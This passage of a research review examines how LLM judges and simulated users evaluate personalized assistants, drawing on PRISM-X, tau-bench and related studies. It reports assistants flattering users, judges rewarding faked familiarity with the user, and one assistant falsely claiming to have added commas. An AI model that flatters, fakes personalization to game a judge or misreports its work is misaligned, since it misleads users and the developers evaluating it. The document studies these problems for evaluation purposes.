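Zhang and colleagues suspected that judges reward answers for mentioning facts about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning...". Ana's assistant could make its plan look more personal, but no more useful to her, by writing "Since you love photographing wildlife" before a list of places it would suggest to anybody, such as Marina Bay, Chinatown and the food courts.

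The researchers had GPT-5.4 identify the answers that mentioned a fact openly, then compared each judge's ratings for answers with and without such mentions. Several of the open-weight judges (models that anyone can download) rated answers with mentions clearly higher. The annotators rated them a negligible 0.03 points higher, and GPT-5.4 rated them 0.07 points lower. Claude Sonnet 4.6 erred in the opposite direction from the open-weight judges, rating them 0.39 points lower. A developer who used Claude as a judge might remove mentions that users don't mind.

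Answers with and without mentions may differ in other ways too, so this comparison can't prove that the mentions caused the higher ratings. An experiment by Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, comes closer to showing cause. They told Qwen3.5-27B to write as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about any user. The judge, an open-weight OpenAI model, had no profile to check the answers against, and its average personalization score rose from 1.90 to 8.89 on a ten-point scale, even though it rated their general quality lower, at 6.46 instead of 8.06.

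Giving the judge a profile reduced the effect but did not remove it. The fake familiarity raised the score from 4.87 to 5.48 when the profile was a random list of traits, and from 0.81 to 1.78 when it was a written persona. The judge could check the answer against the persona, but it still rewarded a model that had no information about that person.

Spohn and colleagues avoid the problem by asking the judge to rate only single traits of style, such as how persuasive an answer is, rather than personalization. For each type of user, they then choose at random whether more or less of the trait counts as better. If an assistant ignores the user and the judge gives its answer a score of *s*, the answer earns +*s* half of the time and −*s* the other half, which averages to zero however biased the judge is. An assistant can average above zero only by working out what each user wants. Because the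 preferences are arbitrary, a high score shows that an assistant can learn a preference, but not whether real people like its answers.

Visible personalization may also help explain some high agreement figures. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment*, graduate students agreed with a model judge 90% of the time when asked to choose the answer that was "more personalized and useful". An open mention of the profile gives both the students and the model an easy clue to which answer is more personalized.

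### The same habits in writing and judging

How a model judges answers may depend on how it writes its own. Zhang and colleagues ranked the five models by how often each mentioned facts about the user in its own answers, and by how much each rewarded such mentions as a judge. The two rankings had a Spearman's correlation of 0.90. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned facts about the user least often, in 5% of its answers, and was the only judge to penalize such mentions significantly.

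With five models, a correlation of 0.90 means the two rankings differ only by one swap between neighbors. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, and five of those rankings are at least this close to any given one, so a match this close would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The link is plausible but needs testing with more models.

Research on self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own model's answers, offers some support. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge favored its own model's answers to medical questions, and neither the quality of the answers nor knowledge of who wrote them explained the preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models judge sets of story constraints that models had selected from a common pool. When the judges didn't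 know who had made a selection, they did not favor their own. Style is therefore a likely cause of self-preference, and naming the user's interests is an element of style.

If so, when a developer uses the same model as assistant and judge, the judge will tend to reward the model's own habits. Choosing a judge from another company helps only if that model writes differently. Hiding the assistants' names also makes sense, because Chae and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to anything labeled as their own, regardless of its actual source.

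### Users judging answers based on their own memories

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), users judged answers to their own questions. Eighty-seven people had ChatGPT compile a profile of them and a list of their recent questions, and they added events from the past month. For each question, one of three models wrote two answers, one with nine of these memories and one without any. The participants chose the answer they would rather receive.

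When the instructions told the model to use memories where relevant, participants preferred the answer with memories in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%, and saw no difference in the rest. When the instructions told it to use memories as much as possible, the gap widened to 34.6% against 49.3%. One participant had a presentation to finish and asked when to work on it. The answer with memories suggested noon, because the profile described the participant as most productive then. The participant rated the answer without memories "much better" and gave no reason.

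The researchers kept the 15 pairs per person in which memory changed the answer most, so these comparisons mainly tested conspicuous personalization and aren't typical of everyday use.

GPT-5.2 then judged the 291 pairs on which participants had a strong preference. Given the memories, the question and both answers, it chose the answer with memories in 67.2% of pairs, while the participants had chosen it in 45.0%. Its accuracy was 58.1%, compared with 55.0% for always choosing the answer without memories. Perfect accuracy was unrealistic because the participants were not fully consistent. When ten of them repeated some of their judgments three days later, they picked the same answer in 34 (74%) of the 46 pairs on which they had first expressed a strong preference.

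The reward model Skywork chose the personalized answer in 81.1% of pairs when its input included the memories, but chose the same answers in only 19.6% when it did not. Its accuracy was close to the baseline both times. It seems to have rewarded overlap between the answer and the memories, whether or not the overlap was useful to the person.

As a judge, GPT-5.2 also did worse than a crude rule based only on which model wrote the pair of answers. Participants usually preferred the answer with memories when GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 5 had written the pair, and the one without when Gemini 3.1 Pro had. Following this pattern would have predicted their choice in 187 of the 291 pairs, or 64%, but nobody could have known the rule without asking users first. A small statistical model trained on participants' choices, using 12 features of each pair, predicted the choices of people outside its training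 data with 72.8% accuracy. Two of the features that counted most were headings and length, so part of what it learned about these users had nothing to do with their memories.

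## Real people and their simulated copies in the same experiment

Researchers can find where simulated users go wrong by running the same experiment with people and with a language model playing those people. Kirk and colleagues did this in PRISM-X. In September 2025, 530 participants from the original PRISM study, born in 52 countries, talked to four assistants and ranked them. GPT-4o then ranked the same assistants while playing each participant.

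### Four assistants and four topics

All four assistants ran on Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, and had instructions to answer in about 50 words. The generic assistant was Llama 3.1 8B without further training. The pooled assistant was the same model further trained on the combined choices of PRISM participants, so it had learned what people tend to like but nothing about any one of them. The tailored assistant learned from the same choices, but its training also produced ten extra input tokens for each participant, which work like words in the instructions but have no readable meaning.

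The prompted assistant had no further training. Its instructions contained a description of the participant, either demographics alone or demographics plus the participant's stated wishes and GPT-4o's summary of their past choices. Of the four, it is the most similar to commercial assistants with memory, which also put text about the user into the model's instructions.

Each participant completed four rounds: one on any topic, one on emotional wellbeing, one on their values and one on something controversial. In each round, they wrote an opening message and saw one answer from each assistant, without knowing which assistant was which. They picked a favorite, then had two minutes to continue all four conversations at once, dividing the time as they liked. Afterwards they ranked the assistants, rated each from 0 to 100, and named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription.

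### What the participants preferred

The tailored assistant came first, followed by the pooled, the generic and the prompted one. Compared with the generic assistant, the tailored assistant had 1.7 times the odds of first place, the pooled one 1.6 times and the prompted one 0.8 times. The order was the same for ratings and subscription prices. Participants offered 43 cents a week more for the tailored assistant than for the generic one, although the prices were only bids and no participant received a subscription.

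Most of the improvement came from training on what people like in general, and tailoring to the individual added little. The pooled assistant's average rating was 4.3 points above the generic one's, and the tailored assistant's was 5.8 points above it. The rankings showed no significant difference between the tailored and pooled assistants.

Some of the tailored assistant's advantage also came from its longer answers. First answers averaged 355 characters for the two trained assistants, 306 for the generic one and 262 for the prompted one, and each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant chose an answer by 1.57. When Kirk and colleagues took length into account, the tailored assistant kept a smaller advantage, and the prompted assistant's disadvantage in the rankings disappeared. They caution that they used small models and did not optimize the prompts, so the prompted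 assistant's last place is weak evidence against the memory features of larger assistants.

### Accurate for the group, weak for the individual

The persona GPT-4o used to simulate each participant was the profile that Kirk and colleagues had collected in 2023. In 2025, 92% of participants agreed that their old text on how an AI should behave still represented them, so outdated personas probably explain few of the errors. The personas left out participants' past ratings, which the tailored assistant had learned from.

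GPT-4o ranked the assistants in two ways. In transcript judging, it based its ranking on the participant's own conversations, and in live simulation, on conversations it held itself. The comparison covers 1,855 rounds without technical faults.

For the group as a whole, Kirk and colleagues estimated a "worth" for each assistant with the Plackett–Luce model, a standard way to analyze rankings. If *λ* stands for worth, the probability that assistant *j* takes first place is

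*λ*ⱼ / (sum of *λ* over all four assistants).

The model fills second place by the same rule from the remaining three assistants, and so on. The worths from the participants' rankings, scaled to add up to 1, were 0.31 for the tailored assistant, 0.30 for the pooled one, 0.22 for the generic one and 0.17 for the prompted one.

The worths from transcript judging correlated with the participants' worths at 0.99, and those from live simulation at 0.98. A correlation over only four assistants can easily be high, but the typical error was also small, at about 0.01. Live simulation put all four assistants in the right order. Transcript judging swapped the tailored and pooled assistants, which the participants had barely separated. The swap is statistically minor, but it reverses the answer to a question that developers of personalized assistants would want answered, which is whether individual tailoring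 beats general training.

In a third version of the test, GPT-4o started each live conversation with the participant's real opening message, which should have made the simulation more faithful. The correlation was still 0.95, but the simulation got a clearer difference wrong. It put the prompted assistant ahead of the generic one, although the participants had significantly preferred the generic one.

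The results for individuals were much weaker. In transcript judging, the average Kendall's tau between a participant's ranking and the simulated one was 0.22, and GPT-4o named the participant's favorite in 40.1% of rounds. In live simulation, tau was 0.11 and GPT-4o named the favorite in 32.3% of rounds. Starting with the participant's own message did not improve the results.

Kirk and colleagues used human self-consistency as a ceiling. They turned each participant's ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the same person gave directly in that round. Tau was 0.57, and the favorite matched in 68.8% of rounds. Because participants made the two judgments one after the other, this ceiling measures how consistently people express a preference in two formats, not whether they would hold the same preference a week later. A simulator therefore might not be able to reach it even with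 a complete profile.

### A ranking that ignores the user

A rule that always names the most popular assistant, the tailored one, uses no information about the individual. It would be right about 31% of the time according to the worths, or about 33% according to the odds ratios. Live simulation named a person's favorite correctly 32.3% of the time, no better than this rule.

The published results also allow an estimate of tau for a rule that gives every participant the group's ranking. The worth model gives the probability that a participant prefers one assistant to another, from 51% for tailored over pooled to 65% for tailored over prompted. Averaged over the six pairs, the group's order matches a participant's preference 59% of the time and is wrong 41% of the time, for a tau of 0.18 (0.59 − 0.41). Using a randomly chosen participant's ranking would do worse, because that person may have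 unusual preferences. The table adds both estimates to the measured results.

| Source of the ranking | Average tau | Pairs in the right order | Favorite named |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 68.8% |
| Transcript judging | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| The group's ranking for everyone | about 0.18 | 59% | 31–33% |
| Live simulation | 0.11 | 56% | 32.3% |
| A random participant's ranking | about 0.04 | 52% | about 26% |
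| Chance | 0 | 50% | 25% |

Transcript judging beats the fixed ranking, though only slightly on tau. Live simulation does worse than the fixed ranking on tau but better than a random participant, so its rankings contain some information about the person or the round. It is unclear how much of this information came from the persona, because all three versions of the test used one. For example, the prompted assistant worked better in some forms than in others, and a simulated user could notice a poor form without knowing anything about the participant.

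The fixed ranking has the advantage of being based on the participants' own answers. A developer with a new assistant has no such ranking yet, but simulated users can provide an approximate one. Once a few hundred real users have compared the assistants, live simulation of this kind adds little information about any individual user.

Accuracy also varied with the topic. In live simulation, tau was about 0.06 when participants could discuss anything and about 0.17 when they discussed their values. One likely reason is that the profile includes a text about values.

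### How errors about individuals cancel out

A simulator can predict a group's overall preferences accurately while predicting its members' individual preferences poorly. Suppose 1,000 people compare assistants A and B, and 600 of them prefer A. A simulator picks A for 372 of those 600 and for 228 of the 400 who prefer B, so it picks A 600 times in total, which matches the real count. But it is right about only 372 + 172 = 544 people, or 54%. The total is still correct because the simulator wrongly picks B for 228 people and wrongly picks A for another 228.

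This simulator is good enough for a developer choosing one assistant for everyone. It would be a bad way to decide which assistant each person should get, because following its verdicts would satisfy 544 people, while giving everyone assistant A would satisfy 600.

The errors no longer cancel when most of them favor the same assistant. If the simulator were also biased toward B's style enough to change 120 of its verdicts from A to B, A's total would fall to 480 and the developer would pick the wrong assistant. Adding more personas would not correct this bias. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) found that simulating more people makes the result for a population less variable but does not remove its bias.

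The design of PRISM-X may have avoided one such bias, the tendency of model judges to overrate answers that openly mention facts about the user. The tailored assistant had no readable facts to mention, and the prompted assistant had instructions not to bring up the longer description when it received one. Simulated users might have ranked the four assistants less accurately if one of them had repeatedly mentioned personal details such as hobbies.

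### The same gap in other simulations

Better predictions about individuals do not always bring better predictions about the group. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* describes a model that predicted opinions on immigration. With 25% of each person's profile instead of 12.5%, the model was right about more people, but its overestimate of the share answering "quite good" grew from 4 to 13 percentage points. On a question about media, more information improved the group prediction but lowered individual accuracy.

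*Mind the Gaps* (2026) reviews similar findings for "digital twins", simulated people based on detailed data about real ones. One set of twins reached 88% of the human ceiling on individual accuracy, although their answers varied much less than people's. But on new material, twins' responses correlated with their human counterparts' at only about 0.20 on average, and drifted toward the average person's. The 88% is therefore a poor guide to how accurately a twin would predict its counterpart's reaction to an assistant nobody has tried yet.

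In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), a Llama 4 model played a game in which people choose whether to cooperate with their neighbors in a network. The model reproduced how cooperation developed across the group, but not the range of strategies that individuals used. The paper concludes that such a model may help to forecast group outcomes under familiar conditions, but that predicting how people would react to a change requires simulating individuals more accurately. An update to an assistant is one such change for its users.

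Simulated users can get even the group result wrong. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) compared methods for inferring a user's writing preferences, first with GPT-4o as the user and then with real people. The two experiments gave very different results, partly because people settled for a text that was good enough. The researchers suspect that their setup made the difference larger. PRISM-X used the same simulator model and came much closer to the human result, so a developer can't assume that a simulator that works on one task will work on another.

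### Position in the list

Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order of the assistants in every round. If order had no influence, the favorite would be in each position 25% of the time.

| Who ranked the assistants | First-listed assistant came first | Last-listed assistant came first |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 24.1% | 28.6% |
| Transcript judging | 33.8% | 15.0% |
| Live simulation | 44.9% | 7.2% |

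The participants slightly favored the assistant they saw last, while GPT-4o strongly favored the one it saw first, despite instructions not to let the order affect its ranking. In live simulation, GPT-4o was over six times as likely to rank an assistant first when it saw that assistant first as when it saw it last.

Kirk and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o receiving the four conversations one after another in a long text, while participants saw them side by side. They don't explain why the bias was larger in live simulation. One possibility is that GPT-4o's four conversations with the assistants were similar, which left fewer differences to base a ranking on.

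Because the order was shuffled, this bias hardly affected the group ranking, but a fixed order could have reversed the result. In live simulation, the last-listed assistant's odds of being ranked first were 0.16 times those of the first-listed one. If the worst assistant (prompted, worth 0.17) had always been listed first and the best (tailored, worth 0.31) last, the tailored assistant's worth would in effect have dropped to 0.31 × 0.16, or about 0.05. Simulated users would then have ranked the prompted assistant first more than three times as often as the tailored one.

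One shuffled list isn't enough to establish an individual's preference. If the simulated Ana ranks four assistants once, nobody can tell whether her favorite won on merit or because of its position in the list. The developer would have to repeat the ranking in several orders and combine the results. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) reports tests of models that rank recommendations. A model can give every list position a fair share of top places on average and still reverse its ranking of two items when the order changes.

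The size and direction of the bias depend on the model. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favored the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, while GPT-4.1-mini favored it on 17, which could be chance. *BayesJudge* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini leaned the other way. Its verdict on two summaries depended on their order in 329 cases, and in 273 of those it consistently chose the later one. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 794 of 908 such cases. Since the same model can lean toward the first answer in one task and the last in another, a developer can't correct for the bias with a figure from someone else's test.

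Newer and larger models tend to have less position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first answer's win rate was from 50% when judges saw each pair in both orders. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model. A simulator based on a current frontier model may therefore have much less position bias than GPT-4o did in PRISM-X. But those judges compared two answers at a time, and four whole conversations may be harder to keep apart.

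In a recommendation experiment described in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), however, people favored the top of a randomly ordered list more than AI agents did. The near-equal shares for participants in PRISM-X are probably partly due to the layout and to participants having just talked to all four assistants themselves.

### A shared taste for flattery and length

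The participants and their simulated copies favored many of the same traits in an assistant. GPT-5.4 scored the assistants' messages from 1 to 10 on several traits, and the researchers estimated how much each trait raised an assistant's odds of placing first. Among participants, one more point of sycophancy multiplied the odds by 1.18, one more point of specificity (concrete advice that fits the user) by 1.33, and another 100 characters of length by 1.15.

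Kirk and colleagues report in their main text that sycophancy and specificity had the same effect on simulated users as on people, and that the effects of length were comparable. Their appendix shows small differences for live simulation, where sycophancy had a somewhat stronger effect, multiplying the odds by about 1.32 per point, and length a slightly weaker one, at about 1.12 per 100 characters. In transcript judging, neither effect differed significantly from the effect on people. The clearest exception was relationship-seeking (acting as a friend rather than a tool), which raised an assistant's odds among participants but not in live simulation.

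Simulated users are more accurate when they share these preferences, but their ratings then can't alert a developer to those preferences. Training on people's choices raised the assistants' sycophancy by half a point, and people then rewarded it. If Ben gives the highest rating to an assistant that flatters him, an accurate simulation of Ben will do the same.

### What simulated users talked about

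In live simulation, GPT-4o chose its own subjects within the given topic. It often picked general policy questions that don't go out of date quickly, such as remote work, work–life balance and a universal basic income. Only real participants raised certain subjects, including abortion, immigration to the UK and the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Kirk and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models avoid them. Participants also discussed recent events, such as the assassination of Charlie Kirk, which happened after GPT-4o's training data ended.

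The simulated users also resembled one another much more than the participants did. The researchers turned each user's messages into embeddings and measured the distance between each pair of users on the same topic. They compared the human and simulated distances with a statistic that is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The statistic was above 0.90 for every topic. Some of the gap may come from GPT-4o's uniform writing style, which also affects embeddings, but the difference in subjects suggests that style doesn't explain all of it.

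The gap between real and simulated users was widest for emotional wellbeing. Participants brought very different problems to these conversations, while their simulated copies brought problems that resembled one another. An assistant could handle all the simulated problems well and fail at many that real people would raise. Average satisfaction among simulated users would not reveal this, because none of them raise those problems.

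### How simulated users behaved

GPT-5.4 also scored the users' side of the conversations from 1 to 10. The table shows the average scores.

| Trait of the user's messages | Participants | Live simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy toward the assistant | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Relationship-seeking | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Self-disclosure | 2.54 | 3.93 |
| Repetition of the profile | 1.36 | 3.62 |
| Naturalness | 7.28 | 2.27 |

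Nine out of ten human conversations received the lowest possible score for user sycophancy. Real people rarely praised the assistant or agreed with it for the sake of agreeing, while simulated users did so routinely. Simulated users also asked for the assistant's opinions more often and revealed more about their beliefs and experiences.

The largest gap was in naturalness. Participants wrote informally, in fragments and with mistakes, while GPT-4o wrote long, polished messages despite instructions to be casual and stay within 50 words. But participants had two minutes for four conversations at once, so they had good reason to be brief. Someone planning a trip at home might write more carefully, and the gap might then be smaller.

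Some of the repetition probably also comes from the instructions, which told GPT-4o to reflect its persona's traits and included an example. The example profile mentions a love of rock and indie, and the reply begins by saying the user is more into rock and indie. Kirk and colleagues count this as repeating the profile. Better instructions might reduce the repetition.

They might not eliminate it, because other simulators behave similarly. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compared simulated and real users in a travel-planning task. Simulators based on models trained to follow instructions stated three to seven times as many preferences per message as people did, while simulators based on models without this training stated about as many as people. A simulated Ana would therefore probably reveal most of her preferences in her first few messages.

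### How the assistants changed in response

The same assistants behaved differently with simulated users than with people. With simulated users, they scored 0.41 points higher on sycophancy, 0.85 points higher on specificity, and 1.25 points higher on opinionatedness, the willingness to take a position. Relationship-seeking hardly changed, and answer length did not change.

These shifts are large compared with the effects of training. Preference training raised sycophancy by 0.50 points, only slightly more than switching from people to simulated users changed it. Training lowered opinionatedness by 0.11 points, less than a tenth of the change that simulated users caused. A developer who measures such traits only in simulated conversations would get the wrong level for all four assistants, even if they ranked the assistants correctly.

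This is partly because of what the users wrote. A neatly phrased question about universal basic income is more likely to get a specific answer with a clear position than a fragment typed in a hurry.

### Feedback between user and assistant

Small differences in behavior can grow over a conversation if each side reacts to the other. To test for this, Kirk and colleagues scored every message in conversations with at least three user messages, then analyzed the conversations with the two trained assistants. They estimated how much each message's score depended on the other side's preceding message, after controlling for the score of the same speaker's previous message.

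The table shows by how many points a score changed when the other side's score was one point higher.

| Effect | Participants | Live simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's sycophancy on the user's next message | +0.057 | +0.057 |
| User's sycophancy on the assistant's reply | +0.151 | −0.084 |
| Assistant's relationship-seeking on the user's next message | +0.074 | −0.016 |
| User's relationship-seeking on the assistant's reply | +0.139 | −0.084 |

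When real people talked to the assistants, each side's sycophancy slightly increased the other's. When a simulated user's message was more sycophantic, the assistant's reply was less so. This reversal describes how assistants reacted to changes during a conversation. On average, they were still more sycophantic with simulated users than with people. Kirk and colleagues don't establish why the reaction reversed. Perhaps a message that is mostly praise gives an assistant nothing further to agree with.

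Relationship-seeking also reinforced itself in human conversations but not in simulated ones. The −0.016 in the table could be due to chance, so simulated users hardly reacted to how friendly the assistant was. Their own previous message predicted what they did next much better. GPT-4o started out sociable and stayed that way, while the assistants gradually became more distant.

Kirk and colleagues describe sycophancy in the human conversations as mutually reinforcing, but the effect is weak. If a participant's sycophancy rises by one point, the assistant's rises by 0.151 points in its reply, which raises the participant's by 0.151 × 0.057, or less than 0.01 points, in the next message. At that rate, the extra sycophancy fades within a few messages. The conversations were also short, and these estimates are correlations, so a third factor such as the topic could have influenced both sides.

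The direction still matters for testing. A developer who used the simulation to test whether an assistant becomes more flattering when users flatter it would conclude that it becomes less flattering.

### Limits of the comparison

PRISM-X tested only one simulator, GPT-4o, a 2024 model given a simple written persona. Kirk and colleagues say that their results describe this common method, not the best that simulation can achieve. A newer model should know about more recent events and may be less affected by order, but it will not necessarily behave more like the participants. *MIMESIS* (2026) gives an example from the original PRISM conversations, in which someone learning English practices small talk. The assistant falsely claims to have added missing commas. The real user accepts this and carries on, but three newer frontier models, asked to write the user's next message, focus on the mistake.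 This is the opposite of GPT-4o's error, which was to agree with assistants too readily.

The assistants were limited too, since they were small models that wrote about 50 words at a time, and the users' choices depended noticeably on length. Longer answers, such as a three-day plan for Singapore, give people more to disagree about, which might make the group ranking harder to recover. The four assistants also differed quite clearly in popularity, except for the top two. Developers often compare versions that differ much less, and transcript judging got the order wrong for the one close pair in PRISM-X.

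GPT-5.4 gave all the scores for traits such as sycophancy. When the researchers had it score samples of conversations three times, its scores were highly consistent for most traits, though they could still differ from what people would give. The scores for the naturalness of simulated users were the least consistent. But random variation probably doesn't explain a gap of five points, and any bias toward text by another OpenAI model would have made the gap smaller.

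Finally, the simulated users ran on an OpenAI model and the assistants on Meta models, so the experiment couldn't show whether a simulated user favors an assistant built on the same model, with the same habits of phrasing. Using one model for both is convenient for a developer with access to only one company's models, but the high correlations in PRISM-X provide no evidence that it is safe.

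## Whether simulated users are too agreeable

Researchers who call simulated users too agreeable can mean three things. Simulated users may speak too agreeably, for example by thanking an assistant that has just misunderstood them. They may prefer agreeable answers and rate a flattering assistant higher than the real person would. Or they may share the assistant's errors because both models had similar training, so that a simulated user likes a plan mainly because its own model would have written it that way.

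Each fault would distort a test differently. A patient, polite simulated user makes the task easier for every assistant and may not change their ranking. A simulated user that likes flattery favors assistants that flatter, and one that shares errors with some assistants favors those most closely related to the simulator. One fault can also occur without another. In PRISM-X, simulated users flattered the assistants much more than the participants did, but rewarded sycophancy in an assistant about as much.

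### Polite and patient customers

The benchmark τ-bench tests customer-service agents, assistants that can look up and change a customer's bookings or orders. A language model normally plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced that model with 451 people, who played customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks. The researchers also ran the tasks with 31 language models as the customer. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

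When GPT-4o played a customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's messages, and 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0%. A person might call the agent's refusal to waive a fee ridiculous, while simulated customers tended to suggest another way of solving the problem. Simulated customers also gave more details at once, such as a full name, email address and order number in the opening message. These comparisons are approximate because the researchers counted words and patterns and did not check whether an angry or accommodating message followed a mistake by the agent.

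The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, which Zhou and colleagues describe as an "easy mode". With the most favorable one, it completed 77.8%, or about 23 more of the 165 tasks. Success rates were below 63.6% with four models that other teams had trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation. The researchers attribute these low rates to the models' trouble following complex instructions, so the rates don't show that these models are more realistic.

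A conversation counts as successful here if the airline's or shop's database ends up in the expected state. The people who played the customers often disagreed with this test. They considered 70.6% of the failed conversations successful, and 33% of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. So although the easy simulated customers inflated the benchmark's score, it isn't clear how much they would inflate an estimate of customer satisfaction.

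A developer who only wants to choose between assistants can use an easy test if it is equally easy for all of them. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared simulators on a benchmark that ranks 12 companion assistants. Compared with the benchmark's published leaderboard, a frontier model told to play the user raised every assistant's score but barely changed the ranking. This shows that the two tests agreed on the ranking, but it doesn't show that either matched real users.

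Zhou and colleagues had little success asking the simulator to behave more like a person. They combined their measures of behavior, task success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. On 50 of the tasks, they gave GPT-5-mini a prompt based on what they had learned about real customers. Its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 because some of its behaviors became less like people's, although others became more like them.

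### Customers who lose interest

The people in that experiment were playing a part too. Someone told to book a flight to Seattle will not decide halfway through that the trip is too expensive. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) studied customers who were spending their own money. They were parents using a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children, and the study covered 2,790 of their conversations with an AI sales agent. Payment records showed that 793 of the parents bought something.

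Chen stopped each conversation at several points and gave a Claude model the text so far and the parent's demographic profile. The model wrote the parent's next message. Another model then rated the interest shown in the real and simulated messages, from 0 (resisting) through 3 (considering a purchase) to 4 (deciding to buy). The simulator's bias is the simulated score minus the real score.

The bias was +0.09 for parents who eventually bought and +0.40 for those who did not. When playing non-buyers, the simulator resisted in 13.5% of messages, compared with 25.1% for the real non-buyers, and considered a purchase in 40.1%, compared with 21.9%. In one case, the real parent wrote "Busy", while the simulated parent asked how much the service cost. However, the simulated and real non-buyers both reached the stage of deciding to buy in 4.3% of messages.

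Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested, impatient or evasive. The average bias over all the parents fell from +0.24 to −0.04, but the simulator now made buyers too reluctant (−0.19) and still made non-buyers slightly too keen (+0.10). The difference in bias between the two groups hardly changed, from 0.30 to 0.29. Chen concludes that the instruction made the simulator act uninterested but did not help it identify which customers should be.

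This remaining difference is weaker evidence of agreeableness than it appears. Suppose that at the same point in 100 similar conversations, 50 parents write that they are busy and never buy, while the other 50 ask about the price and later buy. If nothing earlier in the conversations distinguishes the two groups, a simulator that imitates the parents perfectly as a whole will write "busy" half the time for everyone. It will seem too keen compared with the non-buyers and too reluctant compared with the buyers. The real parents know their own budget and patience, but the simulator's profile leaves these out. Much of the error that remains after the new instruction may therefore come from sparse personas.

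The average bias of +0.24 before the instruction is better evidence that the simulator was too easily interested. This bias also depended on what the sales agent had just done. After a sales pitch, simulated customers considered a purchase in 75.2% of their messages, compared with 45.3% for real customers. After a neutral question, the figures were 4.7% and 3.5%. Because the bias was much larger after a pitch, a developer who compared sales tactics on these simulated customers would overestimate how well pitching works.

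Despite the paper's title, the experiment did not measure how often customers leave. Chen compared messages only at points where the real parent had replied, so the comparison left out parents once they had stopped writing.

### The stance gap

A user can sound agreeable without giving way. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) tested whether simulated users object to an assistant in the same situations as real users. It used 1,777 WildChat conversations in which the user had stated a position and the assistant had either challenged or endorsed it. The main simulator, gpt-6-luna, read each conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message. A judge model then marked which real and simulated messages pushed back, either by doubting or disputing what the assistant said or by insisting on the user's position.

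For each kind of user, let Δ be the share who push back after a challenge minus the share who push back after an endorsement. The stance gap is

*D* = Δ(simulated) − Δ(real).

Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements, so Δ(real) is 12.3 percentage points. The simulator pushed back after 27.1% of each, so Δ(simulated) is 0. The stance gap, *D*, is therefore 0 − 12.3 = −12.3 points, or −0.12. A negative value means the simulator reacts less than people do to whether the assistant agrees with the user. *D* does not measure how often a simulator objects overall, since adding ten points to both of its rates would leave *D* unchanged.

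This simulator's two objection rates average 27.1%, nearly twice the 14.4% average for people. By this measure it was not agreeable enough, and it also objected at the wrong moments.

The simulator's objections depended mostly on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a claim, the simulator pushed back 16.2% of the time if a model judge considered the claim correct and 58.1% if the judge considered it incorrect. The rates for real users were much closer, at 7.2% and 12.2%. One user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole. The assistant endorsed part of the argument, and the real user repeated it. The simulator, which was supposed to be playing this user, explained why the argument fails.

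To test whether an assistant gives in to stubborn users, developers need a simulated user that is stubborn when it is wrong. This simulator instead pushes hardest when the assistant has made a mistake, when giving way is the right response.

Huang also told the simulator to use only knowledge that the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. With these instructions, the simulator objected less often when the assistant endorsed a mistaken claim (41.3%, down from 56.6%), but disputed mistaken challenges almost as often as before. Too much knowledge may explain why the simulator objects to those endorsements, but it doesn't seem to explain why it disputes the challenges.

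The size of the gap depends on what counts as pushback. After 21.2% of challenges, the simulator complained that the assistant had misread it, using phrases such as "I meant". Only 5.7% of real users did this. A model that read 40 of these messages classified about half as restating the user's position. Counting half of them as pushback reduces the gap to about −0.05, and counting all of them changes it to +0.03, which could be due to chance. One of two alternative judge models also gave a gap near zero, on a smaller sample.

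Other simulators reacted to the assistant's stance more like real users did, as the table shows. In these conversations, real users pushed back after 20% to 21% of challenges and 8% to 9% of endorsements.

| Simulator | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | Stance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | −0.12 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | −0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | −0.05 |
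| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | +0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | +0.08 |

The Claude models played users in only about 200 conversations, so the measured differences between them and people are uncertain. Sonnet and Opus were at least as sensitive to the assistant's stance as people were, but they objected more than twice as often. Haiku was the only simulator that objected less often than people did.

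These results are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues. A customer can be polite about a lost order and still correct every factual error, and both habits are common in AI assistants. The experiments also used different models and situations. To find out whether a particular simulator is too agreeable, a developer has to test it on the relevant kind of conversation.

### Assistant bias inside the model

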